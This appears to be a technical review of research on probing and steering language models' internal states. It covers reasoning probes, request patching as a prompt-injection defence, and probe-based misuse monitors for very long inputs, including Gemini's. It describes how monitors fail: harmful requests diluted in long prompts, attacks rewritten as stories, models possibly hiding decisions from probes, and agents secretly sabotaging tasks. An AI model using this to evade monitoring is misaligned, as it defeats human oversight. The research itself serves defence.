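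In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a print statement would output in Python 3. The probe at first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, with confidence reaching 90 percent. At step 38, the model's reasoning brought up the difference between the two versions, and both the written answer and the probe's prediction changed. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90 percent confident from the first step, but the model still went through all four options three times.

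Signs of reconsideration in the text were more common when the model was uncertain. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 percent throughout. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations made up 2.0 percent of the steps in those responses and 4.5 percent in the others. In R1's MMLU responses, reconsideration was twice as common just after a shift in the probe's prediction, but in GPT-OSS the written change tended to come first. Boppana and colleagues therefore couldn't establish whether the text changes the model's internal belief or reflects a change that has already happened.

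Deciding whether a tool fits a simple request is probably more like recalling a fact than answering a graduate-level science question, which may be why Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict the decision so early. The result may not extend to tasks where the model has to work out halfway through whether it needs a tool. It could not extend to cases like the refusals that depended on the first sentence of the reasoning when researchers resampled it sentence by sentence.

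### Rhymes and calculations that the text doesn't show

A model can also plan part of its output before writing it. In a 2025 study of Claude, which Esakkiraja and colleagues cite as a precedent, researchers at Anthropic found that the model picks a candidate rhyme word at the line break, then writes a line that leads to it.

This resembles a model that chooses a tool call and then writes reasoning that leads to it, but the planned word is a much more specific target than a choice between two actions. Prompt cues also matter, because the end of the first line limits which words can rhyme. The steering results in *What's the plan?* suggest that the line break may not hold the only copy of that information.

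Models can also calculate while producing text that reveals nothing about the calculation. Brauer and colleagues used rows of dots to show that DeepSeek V3 can spread a calculation over several positions. They also asked it for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. With the logit lens, they could often read the first number (74) at the early dots and the second (6) at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum (80) appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

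To test whether the model used the first number at those dots, they again swapped in stored attention keys and values, this time from a problem that differed only in that number. Replacing them at every dot moved the other problem's answer up 70 places in the model's ranking of possible outputs. Replacing them at only the 12 positions where the first number was most readable moved it up 65 places, while replacing them at the other 41 positions moved it up only 12 places. The first number therefore affected the answer mainly through the positions where it was most readable.

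Accuracy rose only from 21.1 to 24.1 percent on this task, but the benefit was larger on others. Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason, wrote the filler itself in 71 percent of attempts when the researchers told it not to reason in words. In those attempts, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7 percent without filler to 45.8 percent when it counted from 1 to 25.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a model writing out its reasoning to a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. The words on the board need to help the person continue, but they don't have to record every step, and an observer may misread them. A model may likewise need its written reasoning to reach an answer, even if that reasoning doesn't accurately describe how the model got there. The dots are an extreme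 case because they contain no information about the problem, so the model has to fill the states at those positions with information from the question.

### What a monitor can learn from the reasoning

A monitor that reads only the written reasoning can miss a decision the model has already made, or mistake repeated checking for uncertainty. This problem may grow as models improve. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

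The text can still reveal a bad decision, even if it doesn't show how the model reached that decision. In the "Baby Shark" example, a monitor with access to the list of tools could see that setting the volume won't play a song. The mistake in the Pleasanton example would be harder to catch, because asking for a more precise location sounds reasonable. A monitor would need to check whether the tool requires the missing information, not just whether the reasoning sounds careful.

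Reading a model's internal states could reveal some of what its written reasoning leaves out, particularly when the model settles on an answer early. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1's reasoning on MMLU once their probes reached 95 percent confidence, which saved 68 percent of the tokens and kept 97 percent of the original performance. But a probe that reads only the final prompt position would miss decisions the model makes later, as Mendi and Bent's results show.

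Brauer and colleagues tried to read calculations hidden in filler dots by listing the tokens that the logit lens found most strongly across the dots and having a language model interpret the list. This recovered the intermediate values in 82 to 94 percent of examples, without labelled training data. However, the intermediate values were easy to name, such as numbers, cities or chemical elements, and the models weren't trying to hide them. The method could miss an intention to deceive, which might not appear as any single word.

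Esakkiraja and colleagues propose penalising models during training when a probe can confidently predict their choice before the reasoning begins. This might encourage models to decide during the reasoning, but it could also teach them to represent the same early decision in a way the probe can't detect. Mendi and Bent kept probes out of their training rewards to avoid optimising the model against the probes used to audit it.

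They instead rewarded Qwen3-8B when its decision was correct, with a bonus if cutting the reasoning short would have changed it. This didn't make the decision depend more on what the reasoning said. Cutting the reasoning also disrupts its format, which pushes the model back towards speaking almost every time, and replacing the missing part with neutral filler changed even more decisions. A model could therefore earn the bonus if its decision depended on reasoning being present, whatever that reasoning said.

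## Changing a decision at one position or throughout the sequence

Gong et al. and Esakkiraja et al. both computed a tool-call vector at the final prompt position, but only Gong et al. limited their edit to that position. The conclusions researchers can draw from a steering experiment about where a model computes a decision therefore depend on where they apply the vector as well as where they compute it.

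### Extraction, application and timing

To steer a model, researchers choose an extraction position, where they record the states used to compute the steering vector, and an application position, where they add the vector. They also choose whether to add it while the model reads the prompt, while it generates its reply, or both.

A model first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and saves the attention keys and values of every position in a key-value cache. Each token it generates then attends to the saved keys and values. The model predicts the first output token from the final prompt position, which is part of prefill, so a vector that acts only during generation comes too late to change that token.

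Experiments don't always vary the position where a vector is extracted separately from the position where it is applied. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) studies how models place the correct answer when they write multiple-choice questions. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, steering the answer from A to B worked less well at the final token than at the token before it. The paper suggests that vectors computed at the final token may be less informative. If so, the final token could still be a good place to apply a vector extracted elsewhere.

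### Why an edit at one position can fade

An edit at one position can fade because later tokens still have access to unedited copies of the same information. For example, in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B five worked examples of a simple task, such as putting a word in capitals or repeating it, followed by a new word. At the last token of the examples, a probe identified the task with 100 percent accuracy. But replacing the state there with the average state from another task's prompts never made the model switch tasks, in any of the 28 layers. Setting the state to zero in layer 14 didn't reduce the model's accuracy.

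They then replaced the states at every output word in the examples at once. When they used layer 8 states from the capitals task, the model put the new word in capitals 94 percent of the time, even though the examples in its prompt showed repetition. Replacing one to three positions had no effect, and replacing ten worked only 10 percent of the time. The edit stopped working by about layer 16, probably because the information had already reached later tokens.

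The high success rate applies to only a few pairs of tasks, and the average across all 56 pairs was 16.7 percent. Cheng and Zhang tested only two positions individually, the last token of the examples and the first token of the new input. They did not test the final prompt position on its own, though the information has to arrive there before the model can answer.

### Request patching

In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) edited the model's state at that final position and found that this one edit can be enough to change the decision. They built 15 sets of retrieval tasks, in which a model has to find a piece of information in a text. Each prompt combines a context, such as a short story, with a request, such as a question about where the story takes place. Within a set, every request makes sense with every context.

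Variengien and Winsor used activation patching to copy the last token's state from one prompt's run into another's, one layer at a time, and recorded the model's answer each time. For example, the first prompt might contain a story about Christopher in Valencia and a question about the city, and the second a story about Bob in Paris and a question about the main character's name.

In Pythia-2.8b, the answer depends on the layer in this way:

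| Layer patched | Answer | What the copied state contributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 13 | "Bob" | Nothing that changes the answer |
| 15 to 16 | "Paris" | The request for a city |
| After 27 | "Valencia" | The answer from the first story |

"Paris" is not the right answer to either prompt, so the model can produce it only by combining the first prompt's request with the second prompt's story. This is why Variengien and Winsor call the effect request patching. In the middle layers, the last token's state contains the request but not yet the answer. Later layers use attention to fetch the answer from the story.

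The unedited story therefore helps here, because it contains the answer to the copied request. The second prompt also still contains its own question, whose answer is a name, but by layer 15 the last token no longer seems to depend on that question. An edit at one position can work if it comes after the old information has reached that position and before the model uses that information.

The success rate jumped from 0 to 1 between layers 14 and 15. Variengien and Winsor think the model interprets much of the question at the question's tokens, and attention then moves the result to the last token.

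The researchers tested 18 models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 70B, and kept the 106 combinations of model and task with accuracy above 70 percent. In 98 of them, patching the best layer gave the combined answer at least 70 percent of its normal probability. Patching also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the copied state represents the question's meaning, not just its wording or position. The main exception was a simple pattern-copying task in large models.

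A closer study of Pythia-2.8b compared the patched run with an ordinary prompt that contained the second story and the first question. The later layers' attention patterns and effects on the output differed by less than 12 percent between the two, so the patch seems to trigger the model's normal retrieval process. However, no fixed set of attention heads carries out that process. Some heads helped retrieve the city only when it had a particular name, such as Cusco.

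### Keeping a model on a trusted request

Variengien and Winsor used request patching as a defence against prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains instructions that divert it from its task. They ran the model on a trusted prompt containing a story and a question about the story's city. They then copied the last token's middle-layer state into runs on untrusted prompts, which had other stories and a distraction before the same question. A person only has to check the model's answer to the trusted prompt.

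One distraction told the model to answer and then introduced a second story set in another city. This misled the small Pythia-410m. The other repeated a false statement about the city seven times in Russian, which misled the larger Pythia-12b. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after patching:

| Inserted text | Pythia-410m | Pythia-12b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97 → 100 | 100 → 98 |
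| Second story | 0 → 70.5 | 90.5 → 89.5 |
| Repeated Russian statement | 84 → 100 | 15.5 → 97.5 |
| Instruction that neither model follows | 100 → 100 | 100 → 98.5 |

The patch restores the request but doesn't protect the context, so a model with the right request may still retrieve a false city that an attacker has planted in the story. This could explain why Pythia-410m recovered only to 70.5 percent with the second story, which mentions a plausible alternative.

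The test was also limited to prompts that asked for a city and answers of a single token. In a longer answer, later tokens could attend directly to the injected text, so one patch might not be enough. An operator would also need a trusted prompt for each kind of request. Variengien and Winsor describe the defence as a proof of concept.

### Choosing the extraction position automatically

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out that the best position for extracting a vector can differ between models because their templates have different numbers of tokens. *COSMIC* chooses the position for the refusal direction automatically by scoring candidate directions from the last five template positions.

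COSMIC scores a candidate by adding it while the model processes harmless requests, then measuring how closely the resulting states resemble the model's normal states on harmful ones. It also makes the reverse comparison. The measurement uses cosine similarity at the first output token, in the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless requests normally differ most, so it doesn't depend on how refusals are worded. In one test, a system prompt made the models refuse everything during scoring, and COSMIC still selected the same position and layer as without that prompt in 10 of 12 cases.

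The position the researchers select for extracting the direction depends on how they plan to apply it. They tried two kinds of edit, one of which also accounts for how strongly the direction is normally present on harmless requests. For six of the eight models, the two edits led to different extraction positions. In Llama-3.1-8B, one used the fifth-to-last token and the other the second-to-last. The model is the same for both edits, so the best extraction position can't simply be the place where the model decides to refuse.

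The last template token can also produce misleading scores. In Llama-3.1-70B, scores at the other four positions peaked around layers 25 to 35, but the score at the last token rose sharply after those layers. This token comes right before the first output token, so an edit there can change the late states that COSMIC measures without changing whether the model refuses. COSMIC discards candidates from the last token at layers beyond the typical peak for the other positions.

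### Function vectors and task vectors

Other researchers have tried to compress a whole task into one vector at the final prompt position. A task vector is the state from a prompt with several worked examples, and researchers use it to replace the state in a prompt without examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and researchers add it to the existing state. If either method works, the model should perform the task as if it had seen the examples.

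Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested these methods on up to 36 models, using 11 tasks such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. They compared each result with the same model's accuracy after five worked examples. The table gives the percentage of model-task combinations that reached each share of that accuracy:

| Method | At least half | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
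| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector, best layer | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

Even the best settings recovered less than half of the accuracy in about a quarter of cases. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models didn't respond at any layer. Task vectors worked fairly well in all seven tested models with 13 billion parameters or more. Training after pretraining tended to help function vectors and hurt task vectors.

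Function vectors rest on the assumption that a few attention heads carry a representation of the task. But in Mistral-v0.3 7B, the vector for naming capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, about half of the model's heads. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architecture and training but didn't find one.

Request patching was much more consistent than using function vectors, perhaps because the patched vector has to supply less information. Patching copies a complete state between two prompts of the same kind, and the rest of the prompt still contains a story and a question. A function vector is a sum of averages that has to substitute for missing examples.

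### The cost of steering every token

Steering throughout the sequence avoids the problem of unedited copies, but the edits can build up. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues explain in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) that each edit carries over into higher layers and later tokens, where it combines with new edits. A slightly excessive dose can then make the text incoherent. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering every generated token doesn't guarantee control either, because models sometimes correct themselves at intermediate doses while the vector is still acting.

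For a fair comparison between steering one token and steering all tokens, researchers have to adjust the steering strength. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used a maximum multiplier of 3 for steering all tokens, in both a Gemma and a LLaMA model. For steering only the last prompt token, the maximum was 50 in Gemma and 80 in LLaMA.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, derived an approximate exchange rate for a single attention head:

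strength at one position = strength at many positions × (attention to all the steered positions / attention to the one position)

If a later token gives 30 percent of its attention to the steered positions together and 5 percent to the final prompt token, steering only the final prompt token requires six times the strength to match the attention output of full steering. In a test on OLMo 3 7B, the strength calculated this way came closest to matching that output. This calculation assumes that the other states stay fixed, so it doesn't predict behaviour over a whole reply.

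Zhu and Zhu also steered four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models on five tasks, including safety, politeness and the format of a final answer. They steered one token, five tokens or the whole reply, always starting at the final prompt position. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering the whole reply and did less damage to accuracy on general knowledge or mathematics. Steering the whole reply still gave stronger control in some settings.

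One early edit could change the format of an answer that came after a long stretch of reasoning. The effect might last because later tokens attend to the edited state, or because the edit changed the first few words and the model continued from them. Zhu and Zhu don't determine which explanation is correct. Giving those first words to an unsteered model would be a simple test of the second.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained vectors that act on only a few prompt tokens. These vectors did better on AxBench than vectors applied throughout the sequence. AxBench tests whether a model can work a given concept into its answer while still following the instruction. As with Yang and colleagues' learned safety token, this result doesn't show that the model normally makes the decision at those tokens.

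*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steers a random fraction of positions to balance the strength of the effect against fluency. This limits the amount of steering but doesn't show which positions matter.

### Steering the prompt or the reply

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, compared the two stages directly. Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B acted as an agent in 50 scenarios, and a vector pushed it to act on its own instead of asking the user. With the vector at all positions, the average number of tool calls other than questions to the user rose from 0.30 to 2.10 per scenario. Yap measured each effect as the difference in averages divided by the typical variation:

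| Where the vector acts | Effect on tool calls |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt and reply | 1.01 |
| Prompt only | 0.61 |
| Reply only | 0.02 |

Yap concludes that the model decides how to behave while it reads the prompt. But steering only the reply leaves out the final prompt position, where the model chooses its first output token, so the result would look much the same if the model made its decision at that one position. Three quarters of this model's layers also use a recurrent mechanism that carries information forward in a running summary, so the effects of edits at prompt positions may last longer than in an ordinary transformer.

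Other behaviours do respond to steering during the reply. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) tried to reduce unnecessary checking in Qwen3-1.7B's mathematical reasoning. Vitenko extracted the model's internal states at 35 paragraph breaks in a single piece of reasoning, each followed by a phrase of doubt such as "Wait". A trained model described each state in words, and Vitenko edited the description to change the predicted next step from doubting to continuing. Another model converted the original and edited descriptions back into states, and the average difference between them became the steering vector.

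Vitenko then applied the vector at every paragraph break after the first 256 generated tokens. On GSM8K's school-level problems, the model wrote 45.8 percent fewer tokens and lost 0.82 percentage points of accuracy. On competition problems, the original model and larger Qwen3 models lost 3 to 7 points. The vector came only from positions before doubts, but Vitenko applied it at every kind of break, and some of the model's checks were useful. A separate probe could predict useful checks with an AUROC of 0.84, but neither of two attempts at more selective steering improved the balance between length and accuracy.

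An agent may choose between asking and acting at the start of its reply, while a reasoning model can choose whether to check its work after every paragraph. This difference could explain the contrast with Yap's result.

### Editing the stored cache

Researchers can also change the cache itself after the model has read the prompt. Belitsky and colleagues computed separate vectors for keys and values by comparing prompts whose worked examples included reasoning with prompts whose examples gave only the answer. They then edited one position, once, in every layer:

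new key = old key + c(k) · key vector

new value = old value + c(v) · value vector

Because the model doesn't process the stored entries again, the edits in different layers can't build on one another within that position.

By the time the final prompt token has a cache entry, the model has already used that token's state to predict the first output token, so editing the entry can't change that prediction. Belitsky and colleagues added a neutral token, such as a line break, to the end of the prompt and edited the cache entry for the token just before it. This gave the extraction and application positions the same role in the prompt and allowed the edit to affect the first word of the reply.

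The edit had a lasting effect on style. Llama-3.1-8B wrote out more of its reasoning, and its average answer grew from 156 to 297 tokens. Accuracy improved less. Across six small models and four benchmarks, cache steering beat the unsteered model in 20 of 24 cases and ordinary steering in 19, but on GSM8K it beat ordinary steering for only three of the six models. Cache steering added almost no delay, while ordinary steering increased the time per token from about 10 to 15 milliseconds.

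Most of the effect may come from the values, which carry the content that later tokens receive. In Llama-3.2-1B, varying the key multiplier from 0 to 0.4 made little difference, while the best multiplier for the values was around 6. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) edits only values, because many models encode a token's position by rotating its key, and adding a vector to a rotated key can corrupt it.

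## Monitoring very long inputs: which tokens a probe should count

A misuse monitor has to catch a harmful request wherever it appears in the prompt. A user might paste in several code repositories and place one sentence among them that asks for help with an attack. Latent Guard, which reads only the last instruction token, would catch that sentence only if enough information about it had reached that token. Monitors for long inputs therefore usually score every token and combine the scores. The way they combine them matters little for short prompts but a great deal for prompts of several hundred thousand tokens.

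### Why a deployed monitor scores every token

Scoring every token takes little extra computation because a probe uses states that the model computes anyway. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent the size of the main model, with virtually no extra computation. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a language model reviewer.

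Each token's score is available as soon as the model has processed that token, so an operator can also stop a reply or a tool call partway through. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a monitor of this kind for Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. With 64 simultaneous users, the monitor reduced the model's output speed by 0.6 percent when the probe ran on its own GPU and by 4.8 percent when it shared one with the model.

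### From token scores to one decision

The operator still needs one decision for the whole input, which requires an aggregation rule. Let s(j) be the probe's score at token j, positive for signs of misuse and negative otherwise, and let n be the number of tokens. The simplest rule is the average:

mean score = (1/n) · sum over j of s(j)

An attention-weighted probe also learns a relevance r(j) for each token and gives relevant tokens more weight:

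attention score = sum over j of a(j) · s(j), where a(j) = exp(r(j)) / sum over i of exp(r(i))

The weights a(j) add up to 1, as they do in the model's own attention heads. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a simpler version, the softmax probe, in which the token's score s(j) also serves as its relevance. The third rule ignores everything except the most suspicious token:

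maximum score = largest s(j)

The fourth takes an average, weighted or not, within every stretch of w neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest:

rolling-window score = largest average of s(j) over any w neighbouring tokens

Suppose a harmful request contains 20 telling tokens in a row that each score +6, every other token scores −1, and the monitor flags any input with a total score above 0. These are the results for the request in a short prompt and in a very long one:

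| Rule | 100 tokens | 900,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.4 | −1.0 |
| Softmax-weighted | 5.97 | −0.83 |
| Maximum | 6 | 6 |
| Rolling window of 10 tokens, unweighted | 6 | 6 |

In the short prompt, the mean is (20 × 6 − 80 × 1) / 100 = 0.4, just enough to flag it. In the long prompt, the same 20 tokens are averaged with 899,980 others, so the mean is almost exactly −1, the score of a harmless input.

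Weighting delays this dilution but doesn't prevent it. In the softmax probe, a telling token's relevance is 7 points higher than an ordinary token's, so it gets exp(7), or about 1,097, times the weight. The 20 telling tokens together get 99.6 percent of the weight in the short prompt but only 2.4 percent in the long one. To flag the long prompt, an attention probe would need a gap of at least 8.9 points. Training on short prompts is unlikely to produce such a large gap, because 7 points already give nearly the highest possible score.

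The maximum avoids dilution altogether, but it gives every token a chance to cause a false alarm. If an ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm in 900,000 tokens is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^900,000 ≈ 0.59

For 100 tokens, the false-positive rate is 0.01 percent. A probe could therefore perform very well in tests on short prompts and still wrongly flag more than half of very long ones.

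A rolling window reduces this risk by averaging the scores of neighbouring tokens. If one ordinary token wrongly scores +6, the average of its ten-token window is (6 − 9) / 10 = −0.3, which is too low to raise an alarm. A false alarm would require two such tokens in the same window. If errors were independent, that would happen in fewer than one in 100,000 inputs of this length, though errors at neighbouring tokens are probably related in practice. However, an unweighted window can miss harm that shows only at isolated tokens.

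### The Gemini probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared these rules on real inputs. They trained probes on the states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google used the findings when it added misuse probes to Gemini.

The main training set had 3,175 examples, nearly all short prompts. Every probe except the plain linear ones used a small neural network to transform the state at each token, and several heads then scored the tokens separately. The attention probe summed the heads' weighted averages, and the maximum probe summed each head's highest score. The rolling probe had ten heads and computed attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens.

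For the long tests, the researchers combined coding requests from users with open-source repositories until the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made the long attacks in a similar way, with a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They chose each probe's threshold without using long inputs, and counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. These are the results in percent:

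| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Rolling window (selected for further tests) | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Moving average, then maximum | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| Maximum | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.5 | 0.0 | 82.1 |
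| Trained with attention, used with maximum | 8.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 |

The probes differ by only a few percentage points on short attacks. The mean probe misses nearly all long attacks, and the attention probe misses 87.9 percent of them. The attention probe also flags none of the long harmless inputs. Both of its results are as expected from dilution, and they contradict Kramár and colleagues' own statement that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long inputs.

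Maximum-based probes have the opposite problem of flagging too many harmless inputs. One probe, trained with attention weights and then used with a maximum, caught every long attack but also flagged 44 percent of the long harmless inputs. If errors were independent across tokens, that would mean about 0.64 false alarms per million tokens. At that rate, even a harmless prompt of 10,000 tokens would cause a false alarm only about 0.6 percent of the time, yet the probe flagged 1.9 percent of ordinary short prompts. Errors therefore seem to cluster in certain inputs, so the 59 percent in the worked example is only a rough guide to the risk.

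The number of heads may not explain all of the difference between 7.8 and 82.1 percent for the two probes trained with a maximum. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on the validation data. Probes used with a maximum varied much more between starting points than the others, so a different run could have produced quite different figures.

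The moving-average probe shows why the width of the window matters. It updates a running score at each token and keeps the highest value:

running score at j = 0.5 · s(j) + 0.5 · running score at j − 1

In the worked example, one token wrongly scored +6 after a run of ordinary tokens raises the running score from −1 to 2.5. That is enough to trigger an alarm, whereas the unweighted ten-token window stayed below zero. The running score's sensitivity to single tokens may explain much of the 13.6 percent false-alarm rate.

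The selected rolling probe balanced the two kinds of error well, missing 3.0 percent of the long attacks and flagging 1.2 percent of the harmless inputs. Small differences between the best probes mean little, since only 436 long attacks were left after the researchers removed those that overlapped with the training data. An automated search led to similar designs. The researchers had AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, try about 2,500 probe designs, and both of the designs they picked used something like a maximum. The later one missed 4.8 percent of the long attacks and flagged 1.7 percent of the long harmless inputs.

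### Training on long inputs

The attention probe's failure comes as much from its training data as from its formula. The same kind of probe missed only 1.3 percent of the long attacks when its training included long inputs. But this training cost 22 times as much, because the states for inputs of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the accelerators' memory and had to be moved in and out.

Attention weighting is also a good choice when the inputs in use resemble those in training. On public classification datasets, Kramár and colleagues found that it did as well as any other design. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, compared plain pooling with learned weights over tokens and layers. They tested probes on Llama-3.2-3B using ToxicChat, a set of user prompts labelled for toxicity, and measured F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms.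 The probes scored 73.5 with pooling, 80.5 with one learned weight per token and layer, and 84.5 with full attention. The full attention probe had 35 million parameters and the pooling probe only about 3,000, so some of the gain may come from size.

A better rule for combining token scores doesn't fix every failure on unfamiliar inputs. The selected Gemini probe missed 26.3 percent of attacks that developed over several turns and 42.5 percent of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. The harmful tokens in those tests may never receive a high score, and no such rule can correct that.

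Alfano and colleagues trained on long material from the start. Their training set had 52,387 conversations, mostly sessions in which a model used tools, with a median length of 18,600 tokens and a maximum of 221,200. They compared several ways for a probe to use earlier tokens:

- A tokenwise probe scores each token from its own state alone.
- An attention probe takes a weighted average over all tokens so far. It needs only a running numerator and denominator, so it can update its score cheaply at each token.
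- A recurrent probe keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it at each token, which lets it learn what to retain and what to discard.

The researchers divided each conversation into chunks, such as one request or one action, and labelled the chunks separately. They measured performance with a version of AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates up to 10 percent, the range an operator could tolerate. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1:

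| Probe | Finding harmful chunks | Finding conversations that contain harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokenwise | 0.835 | 0.939 |
| Attention over all tokens so far | 0.786 | 0.930 |
| Recurrent | 0.884 | 0.950 |

The choice of tokens matters much more for locating harm in a conversation than for detecting that there is any. An average over all tokens so far probably reacts too slowly, because an early harmful request can keep the score high through a later refusal, and a long harmless history can keep it low when a new harmful request arrives.

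The labels matter even more than the architecture. In one comparison, a recurrent probe scored 0.900 at finding harmful requests when trained on chunk labels and 0.641 when trained on a single label per conversation. The probe trained on conversation labels was slightly better at classifying whole conversations, at 0.958 against 0.947. A conversation label doesn't show which tokens justify it, so a probe can learn to flag any part of a harmful conversation without penalty.

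Alfano and colleagues also set the alarm threshold by the share of whole harmless conversations with at least one alarm, which accounts for the many chances for error in a long conversation. They targeted 5 percent on a difficult validation set, then tested the probes on 3,217 harmless coding sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens. The recurrent probe flagged 0.56 percent of the sessions, the tokenwise probe 0.65 percent and the attention probe 1.62 percent. The recurrent probe also flagged the fewest sessions longer than 128,000 tokens.

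According to a comparison by Alfano and colleagues, Anthropic smooths linear probe scores with a rolling or moving average, Google takes the maximum over attention-weighted windows, and OpenAI uses attention with a decay, which presumably gives older tokens less weight. All three methods limit how much a distant token can dilute or inflate the current score.

### Language models as monitors

An operator can instead ask a second language model whether the text is harmful. Such a monitor has no aggregation formula to correct, and it may also do worse on long inputs. Kramár and colleagues tested three Gemini models as monitors, using a fixed prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the smallest, missed 11.4 percent of the short attacks and 55.4 percent of the long ones. The larger models did no worse on long attacks. Flash missed 8.6 percent of the short ones and 6.1 percent of the long ones, and Pro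 missed 16.0 and 13.4 percent. The short and long sets contained different harmful requests, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length, but that difference alone would hardly explain why only Flash Lite did so much worse on the long set.

In the experiments by Alfano and colleagues, both probes and language models (GLM-5.3 Flash, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) became less accurate at classifying a chunk as the text before it got longer. The researchers used conversations from a single source, but the later parts of long conversations may also contain harder cases. Only 29 conversations had chunks with at least 128,000 tokens before them, so the result for the longest inputs is imprecise.

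Cost is the bigger obstacle to using language models to monitor every input. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the Gemini monitors, so they combined the two in a cascade with two thresholds. The system passes inputs whose probe score is below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the rest to the language model.

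A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. But Flash can correct the probe only when the probe's score is uncertain. If a mean probe gives a long attack the same score as a harmless input, as in the worked example, the attack passes without review.

### Asking a question after the text

Another way to avoid choosing among 900,000 tokens is to make the model compute its judgement at a token chosen in advance. A prompted probe does this by adding a question after the text, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and reading the model's internal state at the end of the question.

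*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) tested this method on a version of GPT-4o. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence and incorrect answers to factual questions, and to classify the sentiment of film reviews. A probe at the last token generally did better with the question than without it, and the advantage was largest with few training examples. For incorrect factual answers, the probe was also much more accurate than the model's own answer, measured by comparing its scores for "Yes" and "No".

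They suggest that the question makes the model gather relevant information from the passage and concentrate it at the last token, but they didn't test this by patching states or blocking attention. The hypothesis fits the experiments on lists in Llama-70B, where attention heads at the end of the prompt compared each item with a question that came after the list.

The question could also go before the passage, which would let the model process every token with the question in mind. Tillman and Mossing found that using it both before and after was only slightly better than using it after, and it costs far more when an operator monitors for several kinds of harm:

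tokens processed with the question before and after ≈ kinds of harm × passage length

tokens processed with the question only after ≈ passage length + kinds of harm × question length

Checking a 900,000-token passage for ten kinds of harm, with a 50-token question for each, requires processing about 9 million tokens with the first method and about 900,500 with the second. The second method puts the question only at the end, so all ten questions can share the states from one reading of the passage.

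A prompted probe has no per-token scores to dilute, but dilution may still occur inside the model, because the final token collects information through attention, whose weights also add up to 1. The model may cope better than a simple probe because it has many heads and layers, and because earlier tokens may already summarise parts of the text. Tillman and Mossing's longer passages had only hundreds of tokens, so their results can't show how well the model copes with very long inputs.

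They also point out that if the model answering the monitoring question shares weights with the monitored model, training might teach it to hide unsafe outputs when that question appears. An ordinary probe avoids this risk because it only reads the original states, which gives the model no signal to hide anything.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, used questions to monitor agents for sabotage. After every tool call, they inserted a question about the agent's conduct, followed by the answer "Yes." or "No.", which they wrote themselves. Their probes read only tokens in this added exchange, so the number of tokens to combine stays small however long the record becomes. They ran each probe once with each answer and used the difference:

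contrast score = probe score after one answer − probe score after the other

The two versions share the same record, so subtracting removes much of the effect of the topic or setting on the probe. In simulated tasks from SHADE-Arena, where some agents secretly pursued a second goal, the strongest probes reached an AUROC of 0.987. The best language-model monitor given the agent's actions but not its reasoning reached 0.977. On a second benchmark, BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

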